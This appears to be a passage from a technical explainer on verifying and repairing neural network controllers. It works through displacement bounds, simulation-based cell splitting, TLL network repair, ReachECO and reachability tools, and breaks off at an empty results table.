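Suppose the one-dimensional system starts between −2 and 1 and only states with x ≥ 3 are unsafe. The largest first step, β, is 1, from x = −2, and the margin is 2, from x = 1. The test certifies only one step, because D(2) is 2.5, which exceeds the margin. Splitting the set at −0.5 raises the left cell's margin to 3.5 and lowers the right cell's β to 0.5, so both cells pass for two steps.

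Splitting the set into cells helps only if β shrinks with the cell. The published formula uses the largest ‖x‖ in the set, which stays large for a small cell far from the origin. The command bound from the section on Lipschitz constants works better, with the cell's centre as the reference state.

Splitting the starting set into cells does not help with the original problem, where trajectories start between −1 and 1 and there are unsafe states on both sides. The trajectory from x = 1 moves furthest and starts as close to the unsafe set as any other. It fails the test at step 3 even when tested alone, so every cell that contains x = 1 fails too.

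### Simulating one trajectory per cell

The displacement bound ignores the direction of movement, but a simulation shows where a trajectory goes. An engineer can simulate the trajectory from the centre of each cell and bound how far the cell's other trajectories drift from it. If every starting state in the cell is within δ of the centre, every trajectory from the cell is within δL^k of the simulated one after k steps. The cell is safe if this bound is smaller than the distance from the simulated state to the unsafe set at every step.

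Four cells with centres −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, each with a half-width of 0.25, cover the starting states between −1 and 1. Over five steps, a trajectory starting in a cell drifts at most 0.25 × 1.5⁵, or about 1.90, from the simulated trajectory that starts at the cell's centre. The simulated trajectories move towards zero, so they stay at least 2.25 from any unsafe state. Four simulations therefore prove safety for five steps, whereas the displacement bound proved it for two with the same L of 1.5.

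We can do slightly better by comparing, at each step, the drift with the distance from the simulated states to the unsafe states. At step 6 the drift is about 2.85 and the distance is almost 3, so the proof covers that step too.

| Number of cells | Half-width | Steps proved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 1,109 | 0.0009 | 20 |

The method also distinguishes u = −5x from u = +5x, because the simulated path depends on the sign of the feedback even though the drift bound does not. The displacement test could not distinguish them with separate bounds. For u = +5x, the simulation from 0.75 reaches about 2.53 at step 3, and the drift adds 0.84, so the cell fails. It fails correctly, because the trajectory from x = 1 reaches an unsafe state at that step.

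### Discrepancy functions

This method comes from work on systems that move continuously. *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions* (Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan, 2013) introduced the *discrepancy function*, which bounds the distance between two trajectories using their starting states and the elapsed time. The bound must also approach zero as the two starting states approach each other. According to *DRYVR* (2017), which applies the idea to automotive systems, the bound lets an engineer turn simulations into an over-approximation of the reachable set, and its convergence to zero makes it possible to get any desired precision by using smaller cells.

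The simplest discrepancy function multiplies the starting distance by e^(Lt), the continuous counterpart of L^k, but this bound can be extremely loose. Duggirala and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit whose current oscillates and dies away. Its Lipschitz constant is 2.92, so after 5 units of time the bound is about 2.2 million times the starting distance. They also give a contraction metric for the circuit, a measure of length under which trajectories converge. Converting it to Euclidean distance gives a bound of about 0.59 times the starting distance after the same 5 units of time.

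Duggirala and colleagues require the user to supply the discrepancy function. *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* instead computes a growth rate for each short interval, as described in the previous section. Its algorithm uses the Lipschitz constant only to find the region for each interval. It then bounds the growth rate in that region by an eigenvalue of the symmetrised matrix of slopes (the matrix measure for Euclidean distance), which can be negative. For the circuit, the rate is 0.118, so the distance after 5 units of time is at most about 1.8 times the starting distance.

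The algorithm begins with a single cell and refines it as needed:

1. Simulate the trajectory from the cell's centre and widen it by the drift bound.
2. If the widened path avoids the unsafe set, accept the cell.
3. If a simulated state is certainly unsafe, stop and report that the system is unsafe.
4. Otherwise, replace the cell with cells of half the radius, halve the permitted simulation error, and repeat.

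This procedure is sound, meaning that both of its answers are reliable. It always finishes if some trajectory enters the unsafe set, which the paper assumes is open, or if every trajectory stays at least a fixed distance from that set. Duggirala and colleagues note that it may never finish if the system is safe but trajectories come arbitrarily close to the unsafe set, because the cells can keep getting smaller without passing the check.

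The algorithm has to allow for numerical integration errors and for motion between the recorded times. A discrete-time model has no motion between steps, and its only numerical errors are rounding errors, because each simulated step is one evaluation of the dynamics and the network.

The drift argument does not depend on the type of controller. But *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, by Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), notes that tools such as Duggirala and colleagues' C2E2 do not account for neural network controllers. *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, by Duggirala, Fan and colleagues, used C2E2 with automatically computed discrepancy to verify a benchmark engine control system, whose controller was not a neural network. To use the bound δL^k with a network, an engineer needs a closed-loop Lipschitz constant, either from the formula for ReLU controllers or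 from a direct calculation.

### What the cells cost

Four cells are enough for six steps in one dimension, but the same resolution in n dimensions takes 4^n cells. That is 64 for the car, which has three state variables, and 4,096 for a system with six.

These counts apply if the engineer measures distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate. In Euclidean distance, the corner of a six-dimensional cell with half-width 0.25 is about 0.61 from the centre. Reducing that distance to 0.25 takes ten cells per dimension, or a million cells in total.

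Each extra step in the horizon T requires cells that are smaller by a factor of L in each of the n dimensions to keep the drift constant, so the number of cells grows roughly as L^(nT). With L = 1.5 and six dimensions, each extra step requires about 11 times as many cells.

For the car, a single cell improves on the displacement bound. Its centre is 3.5 metres from the wall, and its corners are about 0.53 from the centre, counting radians as metres. The network's weights are not public, so we cannot run the simulation, but the car moves only 3 millimetres per step. With L = 1.067, one simulation from the centre would therefore prove the car safe for at least 28 steps, compared with 19 for the displacement bound. Halving the cell in each coordinate would give 8 cells and prove safety for at least 38 steps.

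We learn something about this particular controller from a proof only if the proof covers at least 1,084 steps. The displacement test can never cover that many. Simulation could in principle, because it shows which way the car turns, but a growth factor of 1.067 per step compounds to about 3 × 10^30 over 1,084 steps, so the cells would have to be roughly 10^−30 metres across. The method would be practical here only if the growth factor were much closer to 1.

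### Measured results with neural network controllers

Splitting also improves methods that compute reachable sets without a Lipschitz constant. Everett and colleagues bound the network above and below by affine functions of the state and substitute these bounds into the dynamics. The bounds are tighter on smaller cells because fewer ReLUs can switch within a cell.

The table shows the error of several methods on a system with a position and a velocity, controlled by a network with two layers of five neurons, over five steps. The error is the area of the computed set minus the area of the smallest box around simulated states, divided by the area of that box. An error of 34 means the computed set has 35 times the area of the box.

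| Method | Cells | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN, network and dynamics bounded separately | 1 | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP, network and dynamics bounded separately | Adaptive | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP, bounded together | 1 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, bounded together | 16 | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP, bounded together | 1 | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, bounded together | 16 | 670.26 s | 12 |

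Splitting the set of starting states into 16 cells made Reach-LP take almost 16 times as long but reduced its error by a factor of 47. Reach-LP with 16 cells was more accurate than Reach-SDP, which uses semidefinite programming, on the unsplit set, and about 160 times faster. When computing time is limited, running a fast method on many cells can be better than running a slower one on the whole set.

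The second row uses the approach of *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020), in which simulations guide where to bisect the controller's inputs. Finer splitting gives a more accurate range of commands, but it cannot make the method account for which command belongs to which state. Reach-LP, which does account for this, had a much smaller error with a single cell.

Everett and colleagues also describe an adaptive version of their splitting. It simulates trajectories from random starting states, records the extremes they reach, and repeatedly bisects the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond those extremes. It stops splitting a cell once the cell's set stays within them. For a safety proof, an engineer could save more time by bisecting only the cells that fail the safety check, as branch-and-bound verifiers do. The measured gains above come from a uniform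 grid.

The same researchers timed their fastest calculation on a quadrotor model with six state variables. It took 0.11 seconds with one cell and 1.74 seconds with 16. But 16 cells are only enough to halve the ranges of four of the six variables. Dividing all six ranges into four would take about seven and a half minutes at the same rate per cell, which is acceptable before a flight but too slow during one.

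### Computing the safe starts

An engineer can cover a large region with cells and use those that pass as X_safe, instead of choosing X_safe in advance. In the one-dimensional system, twelve cells with a half-width of 0.25 cover everything from −3 to 3. All twelve pass the simulation test for five steps, so every start with |x| below 3 is safe for that long. No larger set is possible, because all other states are already unsafe. The displacement test with the same L could certify five steps only for starts within 0.395 of zero.

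Sun and colleagues compute safe starts for their laser-guided robot by working backwards from the obstacles. They divide the robot's positions into regions in which each laser beam always hits the same edge, so that the scan is an affine function of position within each region. They divide the other state variables into small cubes. A solver then checks whether the network could take the robot from one cell of this partition to another in one step. The algorithm first marks every cell that touches an obstacle as unsafe. It then marks every cell with a possible step into an unsafe cell, and repeats this second step until it finds no new unsafe cells. Every start in the remaining cells is safe for all time.

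The computed set can leave out safe starting states. Suppose one state in cell A leads to cell B, and a different state in B leads to an obstacle. The algorithm marks A as unsafe even if no single trajectory follows that route. Sun and colleagues note that the algorithm may not find the largest safe set. It also needs many cells. With a 298-beam scanner and obstacles with 12 corners, it produced 142,487 regions, which took 87 seconds to compute. Sun and colleagues time the separate stages in their experiments but do not report a complete safe set.

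Everett and colleagues also work backwards, from a target set to the starting states that lead to it. A ReLU output of zero could have come from any negative input, so they cannot simply run the network in reverse. They first find all states from which some permitted command reaches the target, split these into cells, and bound the network's output on each cell. They keep only the states from which every command within the bounds leads to the target.

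A calculation that keeps only starting states certain to reach a target works when the target is a goal. When the target is the unsafe set, a state the calculation leaves out may still reach it. To prove avoidance, an engineer must find a set that contains every starting state that could reach the unsafe set, and keep only the states outside it, as Sun and colleagues do.

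## Repairing a controller without losing the proof

Santa Cruz and colleagues published the displacement bound as part of a repair method. Suppose an engineer has a network that is safe when it starts in X_safe, but finds a state outside X_safe from which it fails. Retraining might correct this failure but undo the existing guarantee. The repair method instead changes the network as little as possible and keeps it within the limits on β and L, so the guarantee still holds and the engineer does not have to verify the new network from scratch.

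### Changing one affine function

In a TLL network, an engineer can easily find the weights that produced a bad command. They evaluate all N affine functions at the failing state, take the minimum in each group, and note which function supplies the largest of these minimums. That function's slopes w and constant b form one row of the first layer.

An optimisation problem called Local then replaces this row. It minimises the size of the change, ‖change in w‖ + |change in b|, under three conditions:

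- The state one step after the failing state must be safe.
- The new row's β must be at most β_max.
- The new row's L must be at most L_max.

The last two conditions limit the weights, because β and L both increase with ‖w‖ and |b|. For the car, they become

0.88‖w‖ + |b| ≤ 8.35 and ‖w‖ ≤ 42.3.

The first inequality already keeps ‖w‖ below 9.5, so the limit on L has no effect.

The limits are necessary even though the failing state is outside X_safe. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) point out in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that a TLL network can use the same affine function on several separate regions. A change meant for states near the wall can therefore also alter commands in X_safe.

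### Making the new function active

Changing a row does not guarantee that the network will use it. In the earlier example, max(min(2x, 1), −1), the active function at x = 0.2 is 2x. Suppose the engineer wants an output of −1.5 there and replaces 2x with 2x − 1.9. The first group's minimum is now −1.5, but the network outputs −1 because the other group still gives −1. The engineer must also lower the constant −1 to −1.5 or less. For an output of 1.3, the engineer would also have to raise the constant 1 in the first group to at least 1.3.

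A second optimisation problem, Global, makes these changes. It keeps the repaired row fixed and looks for the smallest change to the other rows that meets two conditions at the failing state. No function in the repaired function's group may be smaller than the repaired function, and every other group must contain a function no larger than the repaired function. In each of the other groups, Santa Cruz and colleagues lower the function that is already lowest at the failing state, because they expect it to need the least change.

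In X_safe, the network may also use the rows that Global changes, so these rows need limits too. The 2021 preprint states this but omits the limits from the printed problem. The 2022 paper adds them for every row. For a controller with one output, limiting each row separately is enough, because only one affine function is active at a time.

### When the problems are convex

In a convex optimisation problem, any weighted average of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and a solver can reliably find the best solution. The limits on β and L are convex because they are upper limits on norms. The conditions in Global are linear inequalities because the failing state is known and only the weights vary.

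The remaining condition is that the next state must be safe. At a fixed failing state, f and g are also constants, so the next state is an affine function of w and b, even if the dynamics are nonlinear. If the unsafe set is everything beyond a straight wall, the condition is a single linear inequality. If the unsafe set is a box, the next state may lie on any side of it, and the point halfway between two safe positions may be inside the box, so the problem is no longer convex. The engineer can instead solve one convex problem for each side of the box and keep the solution with the smallest change.

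A condition on the state two steps ahead is usually not convex either. The second command depends on the state the first command produced, so the unknown weights multiply one another.

Other repair methods are more flexible but require solving harder optimisation problems. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices Through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2022) use a mixed-integer quadratic program that also optimises the network's original training objective, and they test it on controllers for a lower-leg prosthesis. Mixed-integer problems can take far longer to solve than convex ones, and Santa Cruz and colleagues cite efficiency as an advantage of their own method.

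### The car experiment

To get a faulty controller, Santa Cruz and colleagues collected 1,850 pairs of states and commands from a conventional controller that steers the car away from the wall. They changed the commands in 25 pairs near the wall to steer the car into it, then trained a TLL network with N = 50 and M = 10 on the altered data. In simulation, this network failed from the state (0, 2.999, 0.2), where the car is 1 millimetre from the wall and moving slowly towards it.

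The active function at this state has slopes (−0.1442, −0.5424, −0.425) and constant 2.223, so it outputs a turn rate of about 0.51 radians per second, towards the wall. After two steps the car is 0.2 millimetres past the line.

Local took 1.89 seconds on an ordinary Intel Core i5 computer and returned slopes of (−0.0027, −0.0487, −0.0105) and a constant of −9.7845. The new command is about −9.93 radians per second, a sharp turn away from the wall. The lowered function is still the smallest in its own group, but each of the other nine groups must now contain a function at or below −9.93. Global took 6.53 seconds to meet this requirement. Santa Cruz and colleagues then simulated the repaired network from the failing state for 50 steps, and the car stayed on the safe side of the line.

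### The printed repair breaks its own limit

The numbers that Santa Cruz and colleagues print for the repair do not fit together. The new row gives

β = 0.003 + 0.01(0.88 × 0.05 + 9.78) ≈ 0.101,

which is above the limit of 0.0865 that Local is supposed to enforce. The preprint's formula for β gives 0.104, which is also too high.

The row also conflicts with the reported results for the whole network. The paper gives the norm of the repaired network's constants as 5.687, but this row's constant alone has size 9.78, and no single constant can be larger than the norm. The reported optimal cost of Global is 8.97, but the printed objective includes the change in the repaired row, whose constant alone moved by 12.0. The published version adds limits on β and L to Global but reports the same solve times and cost as the preprint, so it is unclear whether the reported run used those limits.

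The printed row isn't the smallest repair either. A change in w has about three times as much effect on the command as an equal change in b, because the failing state has norm 3.0. Keeping the original constant and changing the slopes to about (−0.144, −4.010, −0.656) would give the same command with a total change of about 3.5 instead of 12.7. Under the published formula, β would be 0.061, well within the limit.

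The seven-step guarantee still holds, although the new row breaks the limit. The norm of the repaired network's slopes is 11.03, so L is at most 1.112. If we also take 9.78 as the largest constant, β is at most 0.198. The displacement bound for seven steps is then at most 1.95, or 2.37 with the unnecessary last term, both below the margin of 3.25. The test can certify at most 9 steps for the repaired network, compared with 16 for the original when we calculate β from its printed norms in the same way.

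No repair could have broken this guarantee, because the car cannot reach the wall from X_safe in seven steps under any controller. The experiment therefore shows that the two problems can be solved quickly, but it doesn't test whether the limits preserve a guarantee that a repair without them could break.

### Why one step is not enough

Santa Cruz and colleagues define a failing state as one from which the controller reaches an unsafe state in a single step, and Local requires only that this step become safe. This condition can never guide a repair for the car, because the turn command doesn't affect position until the second step. If the next position is unsafe, no controller can change it.

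The state (0, 2.999, 0.2) doesn't meet the definition, because it doesn't fail until step two. After one step, p_y is 2.9996 under every controller. The original row already satisfies the safety condition, so Local as printed would return it unchanged. The experiment must have used a different condition to get the reported result, but the paper does not state it.

A two-step condition would not be enough either. The car stays on the safe side of the line at step two if the first command is −6.5 radians per second or lower. But a command of exactly −6.5 leaves the car almost on the line with a heading of 0.135, still moving towards the wall. Unless the next command is about −13.5, the car crosses at step three, and the repair has only postponed the failure by a hundredth of a second. A steady command of −8.9 turns the car in time, but finding this out requires looking more than two steps ahead.

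Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues make this criticism of single-step repair in general in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), and name the TLL method as an example. A state can be safe even though no action from it leads to another safe state, as when a car is already going too fast to stop before an obstacle. The repair must then change an earlier action. Looking one step ahead is enough if the engineer already knows the *losing set*, the states from which the system can no longer avoid failure, and treats all of it as unsafe. But computing this set exactly can be intractable, and for some broad classes of systems no algorithm can do it.

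The same problem affects the proposal by Santa Cruz and colleagues to alternate repair with a model checker, a program that searches for failures. They say that each repaired controller is safe at strictly more states than the one before, but neither optimisation problem contains a condition that prevents a later repair from undoing an earlier one. Adding each repaired state to X_safe would not work for the car, because its repaired state is 1 millimetre from the wall. The margin would fall to 0.001, and the displacement test would fail.

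### How ReachECO repairs earlier decisions

ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, starts from a failed proof instead of a single failing state. Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle, and the gap between them shrinks by the vehicle's current speed in each step. Braking reduces the speed by 1 for the next step, and a negative gap is a crash. The controller brakes only when the gap is 3 or less.

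At a gap of 6 and a speed of 3, the vehicle does not brake, so the next gap is 3 and the speed is still 3. It then brakes and reaches a gap of 0 with a speed of 2, and it crashes on the following step. Braking at gap 3 is too late, and no action at gap 0 can prevent the crash. If the vehicle starts braking at gap 6 instead, the next gaps are 3, 1 and 0, and it stops in time. The repair therefore has to change the command at gap 6, three steps before the crash.

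ReachECO does this for sets of states:

1. It computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach at each step, and checks them against the unsafe set and any states already known to be losing.
2. If a box fails the check, ReachECO looks for another action that would make the next step safe.
3. If it finds none, it goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer. Each action can lead to several boxes, and the search must find a safe action for every one of them.
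4. It records each successful search as a constraint. A solver then looks for one controller that satisfies all the constraints and stays close to the original.
5. ReachECO resumes the forward computation from the earliest step that the repair could have affected.

Avoiding two failures may require different actions in the same group of states. The solver then cannot satisfy both constraints, so ReachECO searches further back in time for another way to avoid at least one of the failures. When it proves that states are losing, it adds them to the set of known losing states so that later searches can avoid them sooner.

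The procedure succeeds when it reaches the chosen horizon without a failure. It can also stop early if the boxes at one step lie inside the boxes from the previous step. The earlier boxes then form an invariant set, so the controller is safe for all time.

### What the guarantees assume

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound, meaning that any controller it returns is safe from every starting state up to the stated horizon, including between control updates. They also prove that it always terminates, either with a controller or with the answer "unknown". Termination requires finite numbers of cells and actions, and a solver that always finds a joint solution if one exists.

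The third property is completeness. If some controller on the same grid of cells would pass the reachability check from every starting box, and ReachECO tries every possible action in its searches, it will return a safe controller. This guarantee doesn't cover controllers that are safe but fail the check because the boxes are too large, so "unknown" doesn't prove that repair is impossible. The paper calls exhaustive search "largely aspirational" because there can be too many actions to try. In the experiments, ReachECO tries a limited selection, so completeness holds only if that selection includes the actions of some controller that would pass.

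All three properties apply only to controllers that are constant on cells, meaning that they divide the state space into a finite grid of boxes and issue the same command everywhere in a box. Repair is simple for these controllers because changing the command in one cell affects no other cell. There is also no need to bound a network's output over a region. Kresse and colleagues use *differentiable weightless controllers*, which engineers can train much like neural networks but convert exactly into a logic circuit. The repair is a small additional circuit that detects the changed cells and corrects their commands.

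ReachECO therefore cannot repair a TLL network, or any other ReLU network whose output varies within cells. The displacement formulas, however, generally cannot be applied to a controller that is constant on each cell, because its jumps at cell borders leave it without a finite Lipschitz constant from which to compute L.

### Results on three tasks

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks. In ACC (adaptive cruise control), a car must not hit the car ahead. In Docking2D, a spacecraft must approach a docking point while keeping below a speed limit that decreases as it gets closer. In Car2D, a car drives past two obstacles to a goal.

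| Task | Failures in simulation before repair | Cells changed | Time for verification and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, losing set known, 5 controllers | 12% to 33% of runs | 91 on average | 2 s |
| ACC, losing set unknown, same controllers | 12% to 33% of runs | 153 on average | 19 s |
| Docking2D, controller 1 | none | 5 | 15 min |
| Docking2D, controller 2 | none | 0 | 23 min |
| Docking2D, controller 3 | 24% of runs | 3,309 | 65 min |
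| Car2D, 1 controller | none | 39 | 42 s |

In ACC, ReachECO proved all five repaired controllers safe for all time. When the losing set was known, their average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861, largely because collisions carry a heavy penalty. Retraining on the failures that a verifier found also produced safe controllers of the same type, but it required the losing set, took 25 seconds, and changed the command in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO. Without the losing set, the researchers retrained a ReLU network with a reward for keeping its distance, and all five attempts still produced collisions.

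ACC is easier than its name suggests, because the model allows relative accelerations of up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times that of gravity. A car closing at 50 metres per second can cancel that speed in 5 steps. With a more realistic limit of 10, it would need 50 steps, and ReachECO might have to search much further back. Even with the generous limit, some searches had to look at least 11 steps ahead when distances ranged up to 100 metres and the losing set was unknown. ReachECO could do this only by considering full braking as the only alternative.

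Docking2D is a harder test. The computation ran for more than 850 one-second steps until every box had reached the docking region. In a 2025 competition, no entry could verify even a smaller set of starting states over 40 steps. ReachECO changed 3,309 cells in the third controller, less than 0.001% of the grid.

In Car2D, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the proof failed at step three. It is unclear whether the simulations missed a rare failure or the boxes included states that the car never reaches. The repair involved only 39 of 40,000 cells.

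Most repairs in the experiments needed to look only one step ahead. In Car2D, one step was enough for 1,358 of the 1,453 searches, while 88 needed two steps and 7 needed three. In ACC, one step was always enough when the losing set was known. But an engineer who doesn't know the losing set cannot tell in advance which repairs will need more than one step.

### What the older method still offers

The TLL method repairs a ReLU network directly and keeps its architecture, so the repaired controller needs no additional circuit and remains continuous. The method also avoids using a grid, which at 20 intervals per state variable would have 8,000 cells for three variables and 64 million for six. The limits on β and L are two inequalities in both cases. Kresse and colleagues consider higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge for their approach.

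The limits also cover changes unrelated to a failure, such as adjusting a row to improve comfort or fuel use. After such a change, ReachECO would have to repeat its forward computation from the first affected step.

TLL networks are also fast to verify. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) presents a tool that checks whether a TLL network's outputs stay within given ranges. On the paper's own synthetic tests, the tool was at least 400 times faster than general-purpose verifiers on the same networks. It checks only the network, but a closed-loop proof may need many such checks. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) extends the approach to reachable sets for linear systems.

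These advantages require a TLL network. A TLL network can reproduce any ReLU network, but Ferlez and Shoukry note that copying some deep networks would take exponentially many neurons. Their method's verification time is polynomial in the number of affine functions, N, but the exponent grows with the number of state variables. For a car with three state variables, the worst-case time includes a factor of N⁹.

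The one-step condition is the weakest part of the TLL method, and an engineer can replace it without changing the rest because the limits on β and L do not depend on how the new command is chosen. For the car, looking three steps ahead shows that a command of −8.9 is enough, and Local could impose this as a linear inequality on w and b. In systems where later commands also matter, the problem would generally no longer be convex, and the engineer would need a search like ReachECO's to decide which commands to change.

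## Tighter bounds and longer horizons

For each starting state, the displacement test encloses the reachable set in a ball centred on that state. The ball has radius D(i) at step i and never shrinks, and its centre does not move with the trajectory. Suppose the state is a number that starts between 0 and 1 and increases by 1 at every step. After ten steps it lies between 10 and 11, but the displacement bound shows only that it lies between −10 and 11.

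Most verification tools instead compute a new over-approximation of the reachable states at every step, starting from the previous one. This set can move with the trajectories and shrink when they converge, so a proof can often cover many more steps. However, this method needs more computation, and its errors can build up over time.

### Following the set step by step

The tools start from X_safe and repeat a loop:

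1. Bound the network's output over the current set.
2. Push the set and the possible commands through the dynamics, to get a set that contains every possible next state.
3. Check whether the new set overlaps X_unsafe. If it doesn't, continue from the new set.

If no set overlaps X_unsafe up to the horizon, the controller is safe up to the horizon. An overlap is inconclusive, like a failed displacement test. This loop needs no growth factor or workspace assumption because each bound has to hold only on the current set, which contains all the trajectories by construction.

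Errors accumulate because each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, which may include states that the system cannot reach. Suppose that each step turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin, and that the starting states fill a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. After one step the square has become a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it extends to 1.41 in each direction. The next step turns this whole box, so the new box around it is again 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps every trajectory is back at its start, but the box is 16 times too wide.

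Researchers call this the *wrapping effect*. It occurs here even though every calculation is exact, because a box cannot represent a diamond. Losing track of which command belongs to which state, as in the earlier example with u = −5x, causes errors that compound in the same way.

One remedy is to express each later state as a function of the starting state instead of the latest box. Eight turns of 45 degrees make a full turn, which leaves every state unchanged, so this method recovers the original square exactly. Akinwande and colleagues call it *symbolic* reachability and the box-by-box version *concrete* reachability. Symbolic bounds cover a longer calculation and take more computation, so their tool uses concrete sets by default and computes symbolic ones where the safety check fails.

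### Intervals, linear bounds, zonotopes and Taylor models

The tools differ mainly in how they describe a set. The simplest description is an interval for each quantity. *Linear bounds* keep more information by enclosing the true function between two affine functions of the input.

An affine layer needs no approximation. For a ReLU whose input z can have either sign, Li and colleagues bound the output above by the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph and below by the line αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Their verifier combines these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

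For example, the two-neuron network from the section on Lipschitz constants computes u = −5x as −5 max(x, 0) + 5 max(−x, 0). The next state is x + 0.1u, and x starts between −1 and 1. With α = 0.5 for both neurons, combining the lines puts the command within 2.5 of −5x. The next state is then within 0.25 of 0.5x, so it lies between −0.75 and 0.75. With α = 0, the bounds on the next state are −1 and 1. With α = 1, they are −0.5 and 0.5, which is exact. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so software can search for the best one.

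The table shows how far from zero the state could be according to each method.

| Method | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement bound, system and controller bounded separately | 1.5 | 3.375 | 57.7 |
| Intervals, system and controller bounded separately | 1.5 | 3.375 | 57.7 |
| Displacement bound, exact growth factor | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.999 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.056 |
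| Linear bounds, α = 1 (exact here) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.001 |

The displacement bound ignores the direction of movement, so even with an exact growth factor, it allows the state to be almost 2 away from zero after ten steps, when the state is actually within 0.001 of zero.

A *zonotope* is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The square in the rotation example has its centre at the origin and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating it by 45 degrees changes the generators to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which describe the diamond exactly. Zonotopes can represent the result of any affine map exactly in the same way, so they avoid the wrapping effect in linear systems.

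Zonotopes can also record which command belongs to which state. If x equals β, for some β between −1 and 1, and u equals −5β, then x + 0.1u equals 0.5β, because the shared β preserves the opposite signs of x and u. A nonlinear function generally does not turn a zonotope into another zonotope, so a tool has to enclose the result in a new one, usually by adding generators for the error. Too many generators slow the calculation, and merging them makes the set larger.

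A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error. Suppose the next state is x + 0.05 + x², where x = 0.1β and β is between −1 and 1. Substituting for x gives 0.05 + 0.1β + 0.01β². A Taylor model of degree two represents this exactly, while a linear one replaces the last term with the interval from 0 to 0.01. Higher-degree models represent curved sets more accurately, but their number of terms rises steeply with the number of state variables.

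*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) keeps the polynomials almost linear so that a graphics processor can handle them as fixed-size matrices. A linear Taylor model is equivalent to a pair of parallel linear bounds. Its tool, DiffReach, can therefore pass sets between the network and the dynamics without reducing them to intervals, unlike some earlier tools.

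### Searching over starting states with a Lipschitz constant

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presents DeepNNC, the method most similar to the displacement bound. Both rely on a Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, but the displacement bound compares consecutive states of one trajectory, while DeepNNC compares the states of different trajectories at the same point in time.

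Fix a time and treat one state variable at that time as a function φ of the starting state. The variable's range runs from the minimum of φ to its maximum. A simulation gives the value of φ at one start, and a Lipschitz constant K limits how far φ can fall between two simulated starts. On an interval from a to b, φ is never below

(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2.

DeepNNC finds the interval where this bound is lowest, runs a simulation from the point where φ could be that low, and splits the interval there. It stops when the lowest bound is close enough to the lowest value from any simulation. The same procedure gives the maximum.

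For example, let φ(x) = x² + x + 0.05 for x between −1 and 1. The steepest slope is 3, and the values at the ends are 0.05 and 2.05, so the first lower bound is −1.95. The next simulation starts at x = −0.33 and gives −0.17. The lower bound then rises to −1.06 on both new intervals. The true minimum is −0.2, and further simulations bring the bound closer to it.

Every simulation begins at a real starting state, so over-approximation errors do not pass from one time to the next. But the Lipschitz constant itself can grow. Zhang and colleagues prove that, over one control interval of length δ, the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of

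(1 + L_u L_n δ) e^(L_x δ),

where L_n is the network's Lipschitz constant, and L_u and L_x describe how strongly the state's rate of change depends on the command and on the state. These factors multiply from one interval to the next, so a constant that the engineer proves in this way usually grows exponentially with the horizon.

DeepNNC estimates K, rather than proving a bound, by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring simulated starts by a safety factor r greater than 1. Zhang and colleagues claim that the result is sound even if the search stops early, but their proof requires K to be a true upper bound. In the example above, the slope between the two ends is 1. With r = 1.2, the first lower bound is 1.05 − 1.2 = −0.15, which is above the true minimum of −0.2. If the search stopped there, DeepNNC would return a set that leaves out reachable states. With a proven constant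 the method is sound, but it may need many more simulations.

The published run times are therefore for a method that estimates reachable sets without proving the estimates correct. DeepNNC took 0.4 to 3.7 seconds on six benchmarks. On average, it was 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0, a tool based on Taylor models. Its sets were up to 77% smaller than Verisig 2.0's, but the difference was below 8% on most benchmarks in the comparison.

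The search also requires a lot of computation when many state variables have uncertain starting values, because DeepNNC runs a complete search over the remaining variables for each value of the first. At ten values per variable, six uncertain variables require a million simulations. In a 12-variable airplane model, six variables could start anywhere between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues examined only starts between 0.9 and 1, a millionth of that volume. They concluded that the airplane left its permitted range from those starts, so they didn't need to examine the rest.

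### What current tools can verify

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify control systems, and its benchmarks for neural network controllers let researchers compare tools on the same problems. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition.

CLIPPER treats all steps up to the horizon as one long calculation. It encloses the nonlinear dynamics between upper and lower surfaces built on a grid, then simplifies each surface to one affine function so that it fits with the linear bounds on the network. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can fix a neuron as on or off, or split the range of a state at any step. In two tests with 96 pieces, splitting states at later steps made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states into the same number of pieces, and the calculation took 15% to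 25% longer.

Eight of the 12 problems have a property that holds. The table gives the time in seconds that each of four tools took to prove it, with a dash where the tool failed.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
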